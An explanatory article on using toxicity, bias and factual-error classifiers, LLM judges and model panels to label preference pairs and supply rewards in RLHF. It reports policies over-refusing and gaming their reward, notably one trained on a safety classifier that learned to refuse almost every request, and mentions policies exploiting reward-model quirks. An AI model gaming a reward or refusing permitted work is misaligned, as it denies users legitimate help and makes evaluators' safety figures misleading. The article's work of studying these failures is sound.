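# Specialised classifiers and model ensembles as evaluators of toxicity, bias and factual error in preference labelling

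## What classifier and ensemble evaluators do in preference labelling

Preference labelling is the step in training a language model where a person or a machine decides which of two responses to the same prompt is better. A developer collects many thousands of these decisions, and the model learns from them what sort of answer to give. The step is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three parts: training a model that can follow a user's questions, collecting preferences and fitting a reward model to them, and then optimising the first model against the reward model's ratings. Despite the method's name, other models now supply much of the feedback.

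An evaluator is a model or group of models that scores or compares responses to produce preference labels. Some evaluators are classifiers trained to detect one fault, such as toxicity (insults, threats, hateful language), social bias or factual error, and they output a score for that fault alone. Others are ensembles, which are groups of models whose votes or scores are combined into a single label.

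### One prompt through the pipeline

Suppose a user writes, "My idiot cousin says an Italian invented the telephone. Is that true?" The model being trained, called the policy, produces four different responses because it picks its words partly at random. Response A is courteous but dates Alexander Graham Bell's patent to 1886, ten years late. Response B has the facts right but joins in mocking the cousin. Response C politely explains that Antonio Meucci filed a notice of a telephone design in 1871 and that Bell received the patent in 1876. Response D adds that Italians like to claim other people's inventions.

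Suppose a toxicity classifier scores the four responses 0.02 for A, 0.71 for B, 0.03 for C and 0.18 for D. A common rule is to label the lowest-scoring response as preferred and the highest-scoring as rejected, so the preference pair is A over B. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) applies this rule to five responses for each of 10,000 prompts, using a toxicity classifier built on RoBERTa, a small text model from 2019. In the telephone example, the label is correct about toxicity, but the preferred response has the wrong date because the classifier wasn't trained on anything to do with dates.

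The reward model comes next. It learns from many such pairs to give any single response a number, r. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952, connects those numbers to the labels:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a number between 0 and 1. If the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the predicted probability that A wins is 0.82. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the recorded label. This loss is 0.20 here, where the classifier labelled A the winner. If it had labelled B the winner, the loss would be 1.70, and training would change the scores much more, lowering r(A) and raising r(B).

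The training formula for preference pairs uses only the difference between the two responses' scores, so scores of 12.0 and 10.5 fit the label exactly as well as 2.0 and 0.5. Each reward model may therefore have its own zero point for each prompt, in which case the median or minimum of several models' scores has no meaning. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point this out in *Helping or Herding?* and add a small term to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. Reward models that learn from labels on single responses, such as "toxic" or "supported by the source", do not have this problem.

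In the last step the policy writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Without some restraint the policy tends to find responses that score well because of quirks in the reward model. The usual restraint is the KL penalty (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another). For each response y to a prompt x, the developer subtracts from the reward

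β × log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where π is the policy's probability of producing the response, π_ref is the probability under a frozen reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this stage, and β sets the strength. If the policy has become 20 times as likely as the reference model to write some response, and β is 0.1, that response loses 0.3 of its reward. The penalty keeps the policy near its starting point but does nothing to repair the reward model's mistakes, as Eisenstein and colleagues note.

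Some developers leave out the KL term. *Olmo 3* (Allen Institute for AI, 2025) describes this as common practice and reports no resulting over-optimisation or instability. But about four-fifths of the prompts in the reinforcement learning stage of its reasoning model were mathematics, coding and instruction-following tasks whose answers a program can check. The result is therefore weaker evidence about omitting the term when the reward rests on a toxicity score.

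Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, who used it to reduce factual errors, write its loss for one pair in this form:

−log sigmoid( β log[π(A)/π_ref(A)] − β log[π(B)/π_ref(B)] )

The DPO loss is the Bradley–Terry expression with the reward replaced by the change in the policy's probability of each response, measured against the reference model. Training raises this measure for the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The policy learns from a fixed set of pairs and generates nothing during training, so DPO is stable and needs little compute. It also means that a wrong label affects the policy directly.

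In best-of-n selection, the policy generates n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. This requires no training of the policy. The distribution of selected responses has a KL divergence from the original policy of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16.

### Four sources of labels

Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs roughly $1 to more than $10, while a model's label costs less than a cent. Checking facts takes longer than comparing tone. Tian and colleagues cite an earlier project in which professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes to check a short machine-written biography. Checking 505 biographies cost about $2,000, or about $4 each. A preference pair has two responses to check, so it would cost about $8 at that rate.

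A person can in principle notice any fault, including one that nobody thought to list beforehand. How much people notice in practice depends on the information and tools they have. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took a reward model that averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks and retrained it on pairs that people had checked. The average rose to 71.4 when the annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, and to 74.2 when they also had a written protocol, search engines and AI assistants.

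**An LLM judge** is a general language model that a developer prompts to score or compare responses. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from the LLM-jp project, which builds Japanese and English models, describes a typical case. The model being trained wrote four responses to each prompt. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b then scored them from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, using a prompt that listed usefulness, relevance, correctness, depth, creativity and specificity. For safety-related prompts, it used a different instruction and a scale from 1 to 5. The developers labelled the highest-scoring response as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected, and discarded pairs whose scores were too close. They used DPO to train the smaller of their two models on 154,561 such pairs.

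The judge's advantage is that one prompt covers half a dozen qualities, but its mistakes tend to run in one direction. Lambert describes human labels as noisy and AI labels as biased. A familiar example is bias towards length. The Olmo 3 developers found that their GPT judge tended to prefer longer responses, and in the chat portion of their data they kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens (word fragments).

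**A classifier evaluator** is usually far smaller and cheaper to run than a judge. The safety classifiers in the Qwen3Guard family have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, compared with about 120 billion for the LLM-jp judge. Developers who don't want to host a model can use a scoring service such as Google's Perspective API. But a classifier assesses a narrower range of qualities than a judge. In the telephone example, a toxicity classifier gives no basis for preferring C to A, and it may miss the remark about Italians in D if the remark is polite enough.

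Evaluators of factual error take more computation than the others. For their reference-based evaluator, Tian and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to split each response into individual claims and a smaller fine-tuned model to check each claim against a Wikipedia article. The response's score was the share of claims that the article supported. This method takes many model calls per response and works only where a good reference text exists.

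**A panel** combines several judges or classifiers, so each label requires running all of them. Liu and colleagues had a group of strong language models judge each pair several times. They took each model's most consistent answer, then merged the answers across models so that no single model's biases would decide the label. Filtering new training pairs with this panel alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, compared with 2.3 points for human curation. Showing the judges similar examples that people had already labelled raised the score by 0.9 points over the unaided panel. Liu and colleagues suspect that the judges' limited ability was one cause of the panel's weaker results. The judges were models from mid-2025 or earlier, so a panel of current models might do better.

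Adding judges to an ensemble does not always add information, because judges often err on the same responses. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tests how well models predict people's preferences about advertising in chatbot answers. Eight frontier judges had similar scores, with the best reaching 50.3 in one condition. Qwen3-8B, a small model, reached 55.8 in that condition after training on human comparisons. The comparisons therefore contained information about people's preferences that none of the eight judges had picked up from a prompt.

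A reward-model ensemble is a related method used later, during policy training. The developer combines the scores of several reward models, already trained on preference pairs, into one reward.

### From human labels to machine labels

Anthropic established this approach in December 2022 with Constitutional AI, in which a language model compared pairs of responses against a short list of written principles. The model's choices became the harmlessness labels, while people still labelled helpfulness. Google researchers tested reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) more generally in 2023. On summarisation, human raters liked policies trained on AI labels about as much as those trained on human labels.

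At Lambert's prices, labelling the 154,561 pairs for the smaller LLM-jp-4 model would cost between $155,000 and $1.5 million by hand, and less than about $1,550 by machine. The expense also recurs with each model. Each dataset consisted of one model's own responses, so LLM-jp built a second dataset of 144,131 pairs for its larger model.

Recent pipelines combine several sources of preference data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks down the DPO data behind Olmo 3: 125,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4.1, 10,000 pairs from longer conversations, and another 125,000 pairs that no evaluator judged. For the unjudged pairs, a large model wrote the preferred response and a much smaller one wrote the rejected response, on the assumption that the large model would usually do better. The 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic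 agreement (going along with the user) more than doubled after DPO. Training on the GPT-labelled pairs alone left the rate lower than training on the unjudged pairs alone.

The Olmo 3 developers also found that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and using stronger models to write the responses did not improve the results, and in some respects made them worse. They guessed that nearly all the responses were now good, so the preferred and rejected ones hardly differed. They then made sure that weaker models contributed to every set of responses and used the worst response as the rejected one, which they found critical to the quality of the data.

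Classifiers often depend on a panel of models for their training labels. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a safety classifier trained on more than 1.19 million examples. Several Qwen models voted on labels for the examples that lacked them, and the vote reached an F1 score above 0.9 on a human-annotated sample (F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of true cases found; 1 is perfect). The voters all came from one model family, so any errors they shared would have passed into the classifier.

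### When the score is itself the reward

An evaluator that labels preference pairs scores the responses before the policy is optimised. Its scores are reduced to labels showing which response won, and a reward model or DPO then generalises from those labels. A developer can also skip the pairs and use the evaluator's score as the reward. Olmo 3 does this for open-ended chat, where an LLM judge gives each new response a score between 0 and 1 and the policy learns to raise it. Training then exposes the policy to new evaluator errors at every step, on responses that the evaluator's developers may never have anticipated.

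The Qwen Team used its safety classifier to train a policy. In the first run, the policy earned a reward of 1 if the classifier rated both its reasoning and its final answer safe, and 0 otherwise. WildGuard, a separate classifier not used in the training, rated 64.7% of the policy's responses safe before the run and 100% after it. The refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%, because refusing was the simplest way to be rated safe and the reward gave the policy no incentive to answer.

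A second run added a helpfulness score from another reward model and capped the reward at −10 for unsafe responses and −5 for refusals. Refusals fell to 5.3%, and WildGuard still rated 98.1% of responses safe. The test set held 2,000 harmful prompts and only 210 benign ones, so some of the first run's refusals may have been correct, but the second run suggests that most were unnecessary. The second policy's measured safety depends on the evaluator. A large Qwen model acting as judge rated 86.5% of responses safe, nearly 12 points below WildGuard's figure.

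## Turning classifier scores into preference labels

Developers turn classifier scores into preference labels in much the same way for every fault. They sample several responses to a prompt, score each one, and calibrate the scores so that they work as probabilities. Then they compare the responses in pairs, treating very close scores as a tie and labelling every other pair. A hard label identifies the better response, while a soft label gives the probability that one response is better. When several evaluators score the same fault, developers first average the scores or count the votes.

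### From scores to pairs

Suppose the policy generates four responses to one prompt, and a toxicity classifier scores them 0.02 for W, 0.05 for X, 0.40 for Y and 0.90 for Z. A set of n responses contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so these four make six. In each pair, the response with the lower score is labelled as preferred.

The rule in the telephone example would keep only the extreme pair, W over Z. Tian and colleagues, labelling for factual accuracy, used every pair except those with exactly equal scores. Scoring four responses this way can produce six labels, but the errors in those labels are linked. If Z quotes an insult only to condemn it, and the classifier misses this, the labels on all three pairs containing Z are wrong.

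If the developer drops only exact ties, some doubtful pairs remain. W and X, for example, differ by 0.03, so a label on that pair would mostly reflect noise in the classifier. With a margin of 0.1, the developer treats W and X as tied, which leaves five pairs.

| Pair, winner first | Score difference | Hard label at margin 0.1 | Soft label, k = 1 | Soft label, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W over X | 0.03 | tie | 0.51 | 0.54 |
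| X over Y | 0.35 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| W over Y | 0.38 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Y over Z | 0.50 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| X over Z | 0.85 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| W over Z | 0.88 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.99 |

The soft labels come from the sigmoid function:

q = sigmoid( k × (loser's toxicity − winner's toxicity) )

The developer has to choose the scale k. Toxicity scores lie between 0 and 1, so with k = 1 no label can exceed 0.73, even when a perfectly polite response is compared with an extremely abusive one.

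Training on a soft label uses the loss −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), where p is the reward model's predicted probability that the winner is preferred. This loss is lowest when p equals q, which under the Bradley–Terry model means that the two rewards differ by exactly k times the difference in toxicity. With k = 5, the target gap is 4.4 for W over Z and 1.9 for W over Y. A hard label sets q to 1, so the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Hard labels therefore treat a mild difference the same as an extreme one, and they can turn a small but consistent bias in the scores into a full win for one side.

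With a margin of 0.4, three pairs remain, and Z is the rejected response in each. A reward model trained on such pairs learns to penalise blatant abuse but gets no direct evidence that Y is worse than W. At 0.6, only W over Z and X over Z remain. A wide margin therefore gives more reliable labels but covers a narrower range of behaviour, so the developer has to decide whether borderline responses like Y matter enough to accept some noise.

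### What a score of 0.8 means

A classifier is well calibrated if 80% of the responses it scores at 0.8 really have the fault, and likewise at every other score. The usual measure of how far it falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). It uses the classifier's confidence in its own verdict, so a toxicity score of 0.05 is a verdict of "not toxic" with confidence 0.95. The developer sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence and computes

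ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × | accuracy_m − confidence_m |

where n_m is the number of verdicts in bin m and N is the total. Suppose 600 of 1,000 verdicts have an average confidence of 0.95 and 85% of them are right, while the other 400 average 0.75 and 70% are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8%.

Real classifiers often do worse. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to classify content as safe or unsafe. Their average calibration error on model responses ranged from 11.4% to 28.0%, and several made most of their predictions with more than 90% confidence. The error also depended on which model wrote the responses. For the original Llama-Guard, it was 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on responses from Solar, so a developer needs to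 check calibration on the policy's own output.

Even a well-calibrated classifier can mislead when the share of toxic text changes. Suppose a developer calibrated it on a test set in which half the texts were toxic, so that a score of 0.8 means the odds that a text is toxic are 4 to 1. If only 5% of the policy's responses are toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of even, and the odds at that score fall to 4 to 19, a probability of 17%. This calculation assumes that toxic texts look alike in the test set and the responses, and that harmless texts do too. Some scores also measure something other than the probability that a text is toxic. A score of 0.8 from Google's Perspective API is meant to indicate that about eight in ten readers would find a comment toxic.

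The standard correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling. The developer converts each score into log-odds, log(score / (1 − score)), divides by a constant T, and converts the result back. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) fitted T for six open general-purpose models, mostly from 2024, acting as content moderators. All six were overconfident, with best values of T between 2.7 and 9.0, and the correction cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Four dedicated guard models were better calibrated on average before correction. Hu could not run the same test on GPT-5.4-mini because its API does not return token probabilities. Where those are missing, a developer can ask the model to state its confidence from 1 to 10. For all six models, this stated confidence was better calibrated than the token probabilities but less useful for picking out likely mistakes.

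Temperature scaling never changes the order of the scores, so it affects hard labels only when there is a margin, but then it can change the dataset a great deal. At T = 9 the four toxicity scores become 0.39, 0.42, 0.49 and 0.56. W and Y now differ by 0.095, just under the margin of 0.1, and only two of the original five pairs remain, W over Z and X over Z. A developer who recalibrates an evaluator therefore has to choose the margin again.

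Calibrated scores also give soft labels a definite meaning. If the original scores are true probabilities and the responses' faults are independent, the chance that Z is toxic and Y is not is 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54, and the chance of the reverse is 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04. When exactly one of them is toxic, it is therefore Z in 0.54 / 0.58, or 93%, of cases. The sigmoid of the difference in log-odds gives the same figure. For W and X, this formula gives a fairly confident 0.72, although there is only a 7% chance that exactly one is toxic, so log-odds labels still need a margin on the probabilities themselves.

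### Weighing toxicity against helpfulness

Labelling by toxicity alone would always rank W first, even if W were a bare refusal. A developer could have another evaluator score the four responses for helpfulness, then combine the two scores as helpfulness − v × toxicity, where v is the weight on toxicity.

| Response | Toxicity | Helpfulness | Total, v = 0.5 | Total, v = 1 | Total, v = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
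| W | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.18 | −0.20 |
| X | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.575 | 0.55 | −0.40 |
| Y | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 | −7.10 |
| Z | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | −17.05 |

The label changes from Y over X at v = 0.5 to X over Y at v = 1, with the switch at v = 0.30 / 0.35, or about 0.86. Above v = 13.3, the refusal W also beats X, because at that weight a toxicity difference of 0.03 outweighs a useful answer. Recalibration can also reverse the label, even when the order of the toxicity scores stays the same. With those scores adjusted at T = 9 and v still at 1, Y beats X again, by 0.41 to 0.18.

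Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, measured how changing one reward's weight affects a trained policy. They rewarded long answers to factual questions for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness, and lowered only the weight on relevance, from 0.4 to 0.2. Answers became 46% longer. The share of sentences without factual errors rose from 76% to 86%, and the share of relevant sentence parts fell from 64% to 43%. These figures come from the same reward models used in training, but the researchers saw the same pattern in 24 of the 30 examples they read.

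A hard gate avoids this kind of trade by ruling out every response above a toxicity threshold and comparing the rest on helpfulness. Y wins with a threshold of 0.5, but X wins if the threshold is 0.3. The gate is easy to explain, but it treats scores of 0.49 and 0.51 as opposites and depends heavily on the classifier's false alarms. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models Hu tested, flagged 85% of benign content. As a gate, it would throw out most good responses, and temperature scaling would not help because it cannot move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other.

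Lexical order compares toxicity first and uses helpfulness only to break ties. With a margin of 0.1, W and X tie on toxicity and X wins because it is more helpful, so the pair no longer has to be discarded. But combining a margin with lexical order can produce labels that contradict each other. Suppose three responses have toxicity 0.02, 0.10 and 0.18, and the more toxic ones are also more helpful. Neighbouring responses tie on toxicity, so the second beats the first and the third beats the second. The first and third differ by 0.16, so the first beats the third. No set of reward scores can fit all three labels. Sorting the responses into fixed toxicity bands before comparing them removes the cycle, but two responses with nearly equal toxicity can then fall into different bands, and the less toxic one wins however unhelpful it is.

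### Safe RLHF and a separate cost model

Another option is to keep helpfulness and harm separate until policy training. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers compare each pair of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and mark every response as safe or unsafe. The workers agreed with each other more often on the separate questions (69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety) than on a single overall preference (61.7%).

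The helpfulness labels train an ordinary reward model R. The harm labels train a cost model C, which gives more harmful responses a higher number. For a pair in which response a is the more harmful, its loss is

−log sigmoid( C(a) − C(b) ) − log sigmoid( s_a × C(a) ) − log sigmoid( s_b × C(b) )

where s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The others push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it, which gives the cost a fixed zero point. A developer could supply both kinds of label from a classifier, taking the comparison from the scores and the sign from a threshold.

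The policy then maximises average reward subject to a limit on average cost:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0

The constant d sets how strict the limit is. In practice the score for each response is R − λC, again a weighted sum, but training adjusts the weight λ as it proceeds. The weight rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once the policy meets it.

Three rounds of this training, with new adversarial prompts from the second round on, cut the share of harmful responses on the test prompts from 53.08% to 2.45%, according to human raters, and helpfulness ratings rose as well. Some of the gain may come from the new prompts and the repeated labelling. A comparison with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100 is a better test of the adaptive weight λ. The extreme weights sacrificed one goal for the other, and GPT-4 judged that even the moderate values of 1 and 2 improved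 the policy less than the adaptive λ did. Dai and colleagues also tried using the raw output of a safety classifier as the cost, but this reduced harm much less than the cost model did, which suggests that comparisons between responses carry information that a safe-or-unsafe verdict leaves out.

The constraint applies only to the average, so with d at zero, three responses with a cost of −2 offset one with a cost of +6. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained policy meets even this limit, and replaces the limit with one that holds with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and trades reward against cost during generation. In all these methods, the limit applies to the cost model's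 estimates, and the unified cost model of Dai and colleagues classified about 86% of test responses correctly.

### Rule-Based Rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's different approach to setting the weights. The researchers wanted tighter control than general instructions to annotators allow. In one of their experiments, when users were thinking of self-harm, some annotators had preferred responses that gave a US hotline number, which is no use to people elsewhere.

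The method splits the desired behaviour into simple statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true of a response. These probabilities, together with a few that summarise them, become the features φ in a linear formula:

total reward = R_rm + Σ w_i φ_i

R_rm is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. To find the weights w, the researchers generated four responses of known quality for each of about 6,700 prompts, typically one ideal response, two flawed and one unacceptable. For every pair with a known order they minimised

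max( 0, 1 + total(worse) − total(better) )

If the better response totals 1.2 and the worse 0.8, the loss is 0.6, and it reaches zero once the better response leads by at least 1. Both totals include the helpfulness score, R_rm, so the fit finds weights large enough to outweigh it where the rules require. This addresses the mismatched scales in a hand-set sum. The fit takes a few minutes on a laptop, and the only human labels were for 518 responses used to tune the grader's prompts.

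Hand-set weights between −1 and 1 generally led to more unnecessary refusals than the fitted ones. Multiplying them by ten made the policy about as safe as one trained on human safety labels, with fewer refusals.

| Policy | Responses free of unsafe content | Safe requests answered | F1 of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
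| With Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

Members of the research team made these judgements without knowing which policy had written a response. Rule-Based Rewards did clearly better than human safety labels, entirely because the policy trained with them answered more safe requests. Its lead over the helpfulness-only policy is 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8, so it could be chance. A test on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations shows a clearer difference between those two policies. Llama Guard 2, a classifier not used in training, rated 85.7% of the helpfulness-only policy's responses safe, compared with 95.2% for the policy with Rule-Based Rewards.

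The approach needs an accurate grader. The largest model judged 93.6% of the statements correctly, and the smallest only 43.8%. The approach also needs behaviour that simple statements can describe, so Mu and colleagues expect it to be harder to apply to tasks such as judging whether an essay is good.

### Labels, rewards and reward-model inputs

A developer can use a classifier's score to label pairs, as a direct reward, or as an input to the reward model.

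Labelling pairs takes the least compute, since the classifier never runs during training. The developer can inspect the pairs, discard doubtful ones and use DPO. For hard labels, the classifier only has to rank the two responses correctly, so its scores can be poorly calibrated. The weakness is that the pairs may not cover enough kinds of bad response. Mu and colleagues' first reward model trained with human safety labels produced a policy that refused every safe request in their test set. Only a third of the data for safe requests contained a refusal marked as bad, so the reward model had learned to score refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The safety data made up 1% of the reward model's training set. A classifier's labels would leave the same gap if the sampled responses included too few bad refusals.

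A direct reward closes that gap, because the evaluator can penalise an unnecessary refusal whenever the policy writes one. In *SAVeR²* (2026), for example, a language model grades the policy's reasoning and final answer. Its safety reward adds three weighted components to a base score, and equal weights gave the best results on two safety benchmarks. Written scoring guidelines also brought the grader's scores closer to those of human annotators.

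Direct rewards can also target the part of a response that raised its toxicity score. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 with the Perspective toxicity score, first as a single reward of 1 − score for the whole text and then sentence by sentence. Each sentence's reward was the score of the text before it was added minus the score afterwards. If the running score is 0.05, then 0.60, then 0.55, the rewards are −0.05, −0.55 and +0.05. They add up to minus the final score, so the overall penalty is the same as with the single reward, but most of it falls on the second sentence. The most toxic of four samples per prompt averaged 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards, which also kept the text more fluent. Perspective supplied both the rewards and the toxicity measurements, so the results do not rule out that the policy had learned to exploit Perspective's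 errors. The method also needs a classifier call for every sentence.

As an input to the reward model, the score no longer needs a weight chosen by the developer, because human preferences determine how much it counts. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, tested this on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of about 169,000 human comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness. Their hybrid model computes

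r = w·h + φ·f + ψ·(h ⊙ f)

Here h is a language model's numerical representation of the text, and f contains the response's length, its toxicity score, whether it is a refusal, and its similarity to the prompt. The equation's last term lets the effect of a given toxicity score vary with the text.

The best of ten base models ranked 72% of the test pairs correctly from the text alone and 83% with all four inputs. Adding only toxicity raised accuracy to 78%, more than any other single input did. The gain from all four is a little surprising, since preferred and rejected responses had nearly the same average length, refusal rate and similarity to the prompt. Oprea and Bâra attribute the gain to interactions between the inputs and the text. They did not train a policy against the reward model, and a policy might learn to raise its reward through length or refusals if the model scores them highly.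 The toxicity classifier also must run every time the reward model scores a response, so this use saves no computation over a direct reward.

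## Scoring toxicity

To build a toxicity classifier, developers collect comments from websites, give crowdworkers a short definition of toxicity, and ask several of them to rate each comment. A model then learns to predict from the text what fraction of raters called the comment toxic. If seven of ten did, the training target is 0.7. The usual loss has the same form as the soft-label loss above, so it is lowest when the model's score equals the target. The trained classifier can give any text, including a chatbot's responses, a score between 0 and 1, even if the training data held only comments by people.

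### Perspective API

Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, was the standard toxicity classifier for most of the past decade. It opened in 2017 and by 2021 handled 500 million requests a day, including those from the comment sections of the New York Times and other publishers. It covers 18 languages and scores text for toxicity and for attributes such as insult, threat, profanity and identity attack. Jigsaw will close it on 31 December 2026.

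Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is impolite or unreasonable and would probably cause others to quit the conversation. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 241 papers that used or studied Jigsaw's Perspective API, points out that raters could mark a comment as toxic if it met either condition alone. A joking insult between friends could therefore count as toxic even if nobody minded it.

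The scores are also hard to interpret. Jigsaw meant them to reflect the share of readers who would find a comment toxic, but Hartmann and colleagues conclude that they match neither agreement among raters nor a comment's severity. Jigsaw normalised them against a dataset that was half toxic, so they overstate the risk when a policy rarely produces toxic text.

According to the same survey, Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, and its documentation didn't mention this. The limit matters more for chatbots than for comment sections because many chatbot answers are several times that length. Two responses with the same polite opening could get the same score whatever came afterwards, so a team that sent whole responses to the service may have labelled them by their first paragraph.

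Other classifiers share Perspective's definition of toxicity because they were trained on Jigsaw's public data. Detoxify is the most widely used open classifier of this kind, and its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

### Adding the prompt and a written policy

Most of Perspective's successors are guard models, which can take the prompt as input along with the response. The prompt often determines what a response means. "Half a teaspoon in his tea every evening" is harmless advice if the user asked about honey for a cough, but criminal if they asked about poison. A classifier that takes only the response as input has to give the same score in both cases.

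Guard models differ in how they use a written policy that defines violations. Meta's Llama Guard 3 uses 14 hazard categories to label text "safe" or "unsafe", and gives the category for unsafe text. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, gives three yes-or-no verdicts: whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. Google's ShieldGemma takes the policy as part of its input and compares the probabilities of answering "Yes" and "No" when asked whether the text violates it. This produces a score between 0 and 1 that a developer can use to rank responses.

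A developer can change such a policy without retraining the model, but the new wording may not have the intended effect. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested this on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs. Members of the targeted communities had judged whether each use was derogatory or reclaimed, meaning that the community uses the word for itself with pride or affection. When Chance and Chang added to ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed use is not a violation, the average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The F1 score for identifying reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64, mainly because the model had flagged too much before. The gain for preference labels is smaller than the F1 scores suggest, because a label depends on the difference between the two scores in a pair, and the average gap between the two kinds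 of use widened by only 0.07.

Qwen3Guard handles disagreement about policy with a third verdict, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. To find such cases, the Qwen Team split its training data in half and trained a strict and a lenient classifier on each half by varying the proportion of safe examples. Each pair then labelled the other half, and examples on which the two classifiers disagreed were marked controversial. A developer can count controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The better mode varied between test sets. For the 4-billion-parameter version, F1 on one set of prompts was 90.9 in strict mode and 75.3 in loose mode, while on another it was 66.2 and 80.9. The people who labelled the two sets evidently had different ideas of what was unsafe.

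The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares the main guard models on their ability to identify unsafe responses. These are average F1 scores:

| Guard model | Seven English test sets | One test set in 17 languages |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 62.2 | 46.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 67.5 | 53.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 70.7 | 65.8 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 78.1 | 69.5 |
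| WildGuard 7B | 79.9 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 83.9 | 77.6 |

The Qwen Team used whichever mode scored better on each test set, an advantage the other models did not have. This makes little difference on English responses, where strict mode alone averages 83.6. On English prompts, the reported average is 90.0, but either mode alone averages about 86, slightly below PolyGuard's 87.0.

Newer versions are not always better. Llama Guard 4 trails Llama Guard 3 in both columns. *GuardReasoner* (2025), which introduces a guard model that reasons before giving its verdict, found that Llama Guard 3 did slightly worse than Llama Guard 2 on responses (65.0 against 67.0). It also found that general-purpose models accessed through an API often refused to classify harmful text, and it counted each refusal as a verdict of "harmful". A developer who does the same when labelling pairs will record some verdicts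 that the model never gave.

Guard models also disagree about which texts are unsafe. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Qwen3Guard and another guard model, MD-Judge, reached 0.60, but Llama Guard agreed less with either. In one subset of the data, 69% of Llama Guard's verdicts concerned intellectual property or privacy. A developer who wants only toxicity labels therefore has to check the category as well as the verdict.

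### Toxicity scores as rewards

Before guard models became common, researchers often trained small language models directly on a toxicity score. Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained their own classifier on about 1.8 million comments that Jigsaw's raters had scored. They designed it to reduce false alarms on identity words, then used its scores as the reward for training a small version of GPT-2. The trained model produced less toxic text than earlier methods did, including on prompts about gender, race and religion.

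The sentence rewards of Wu and colleagues, described above for their effect on toxicity, came from Perspective. If P is its score and y₁ to y_j are the first j sentences, the reward for sentence j is

r_j = P(y₁ … y_{j−1}) − P(y₁ … y_j)

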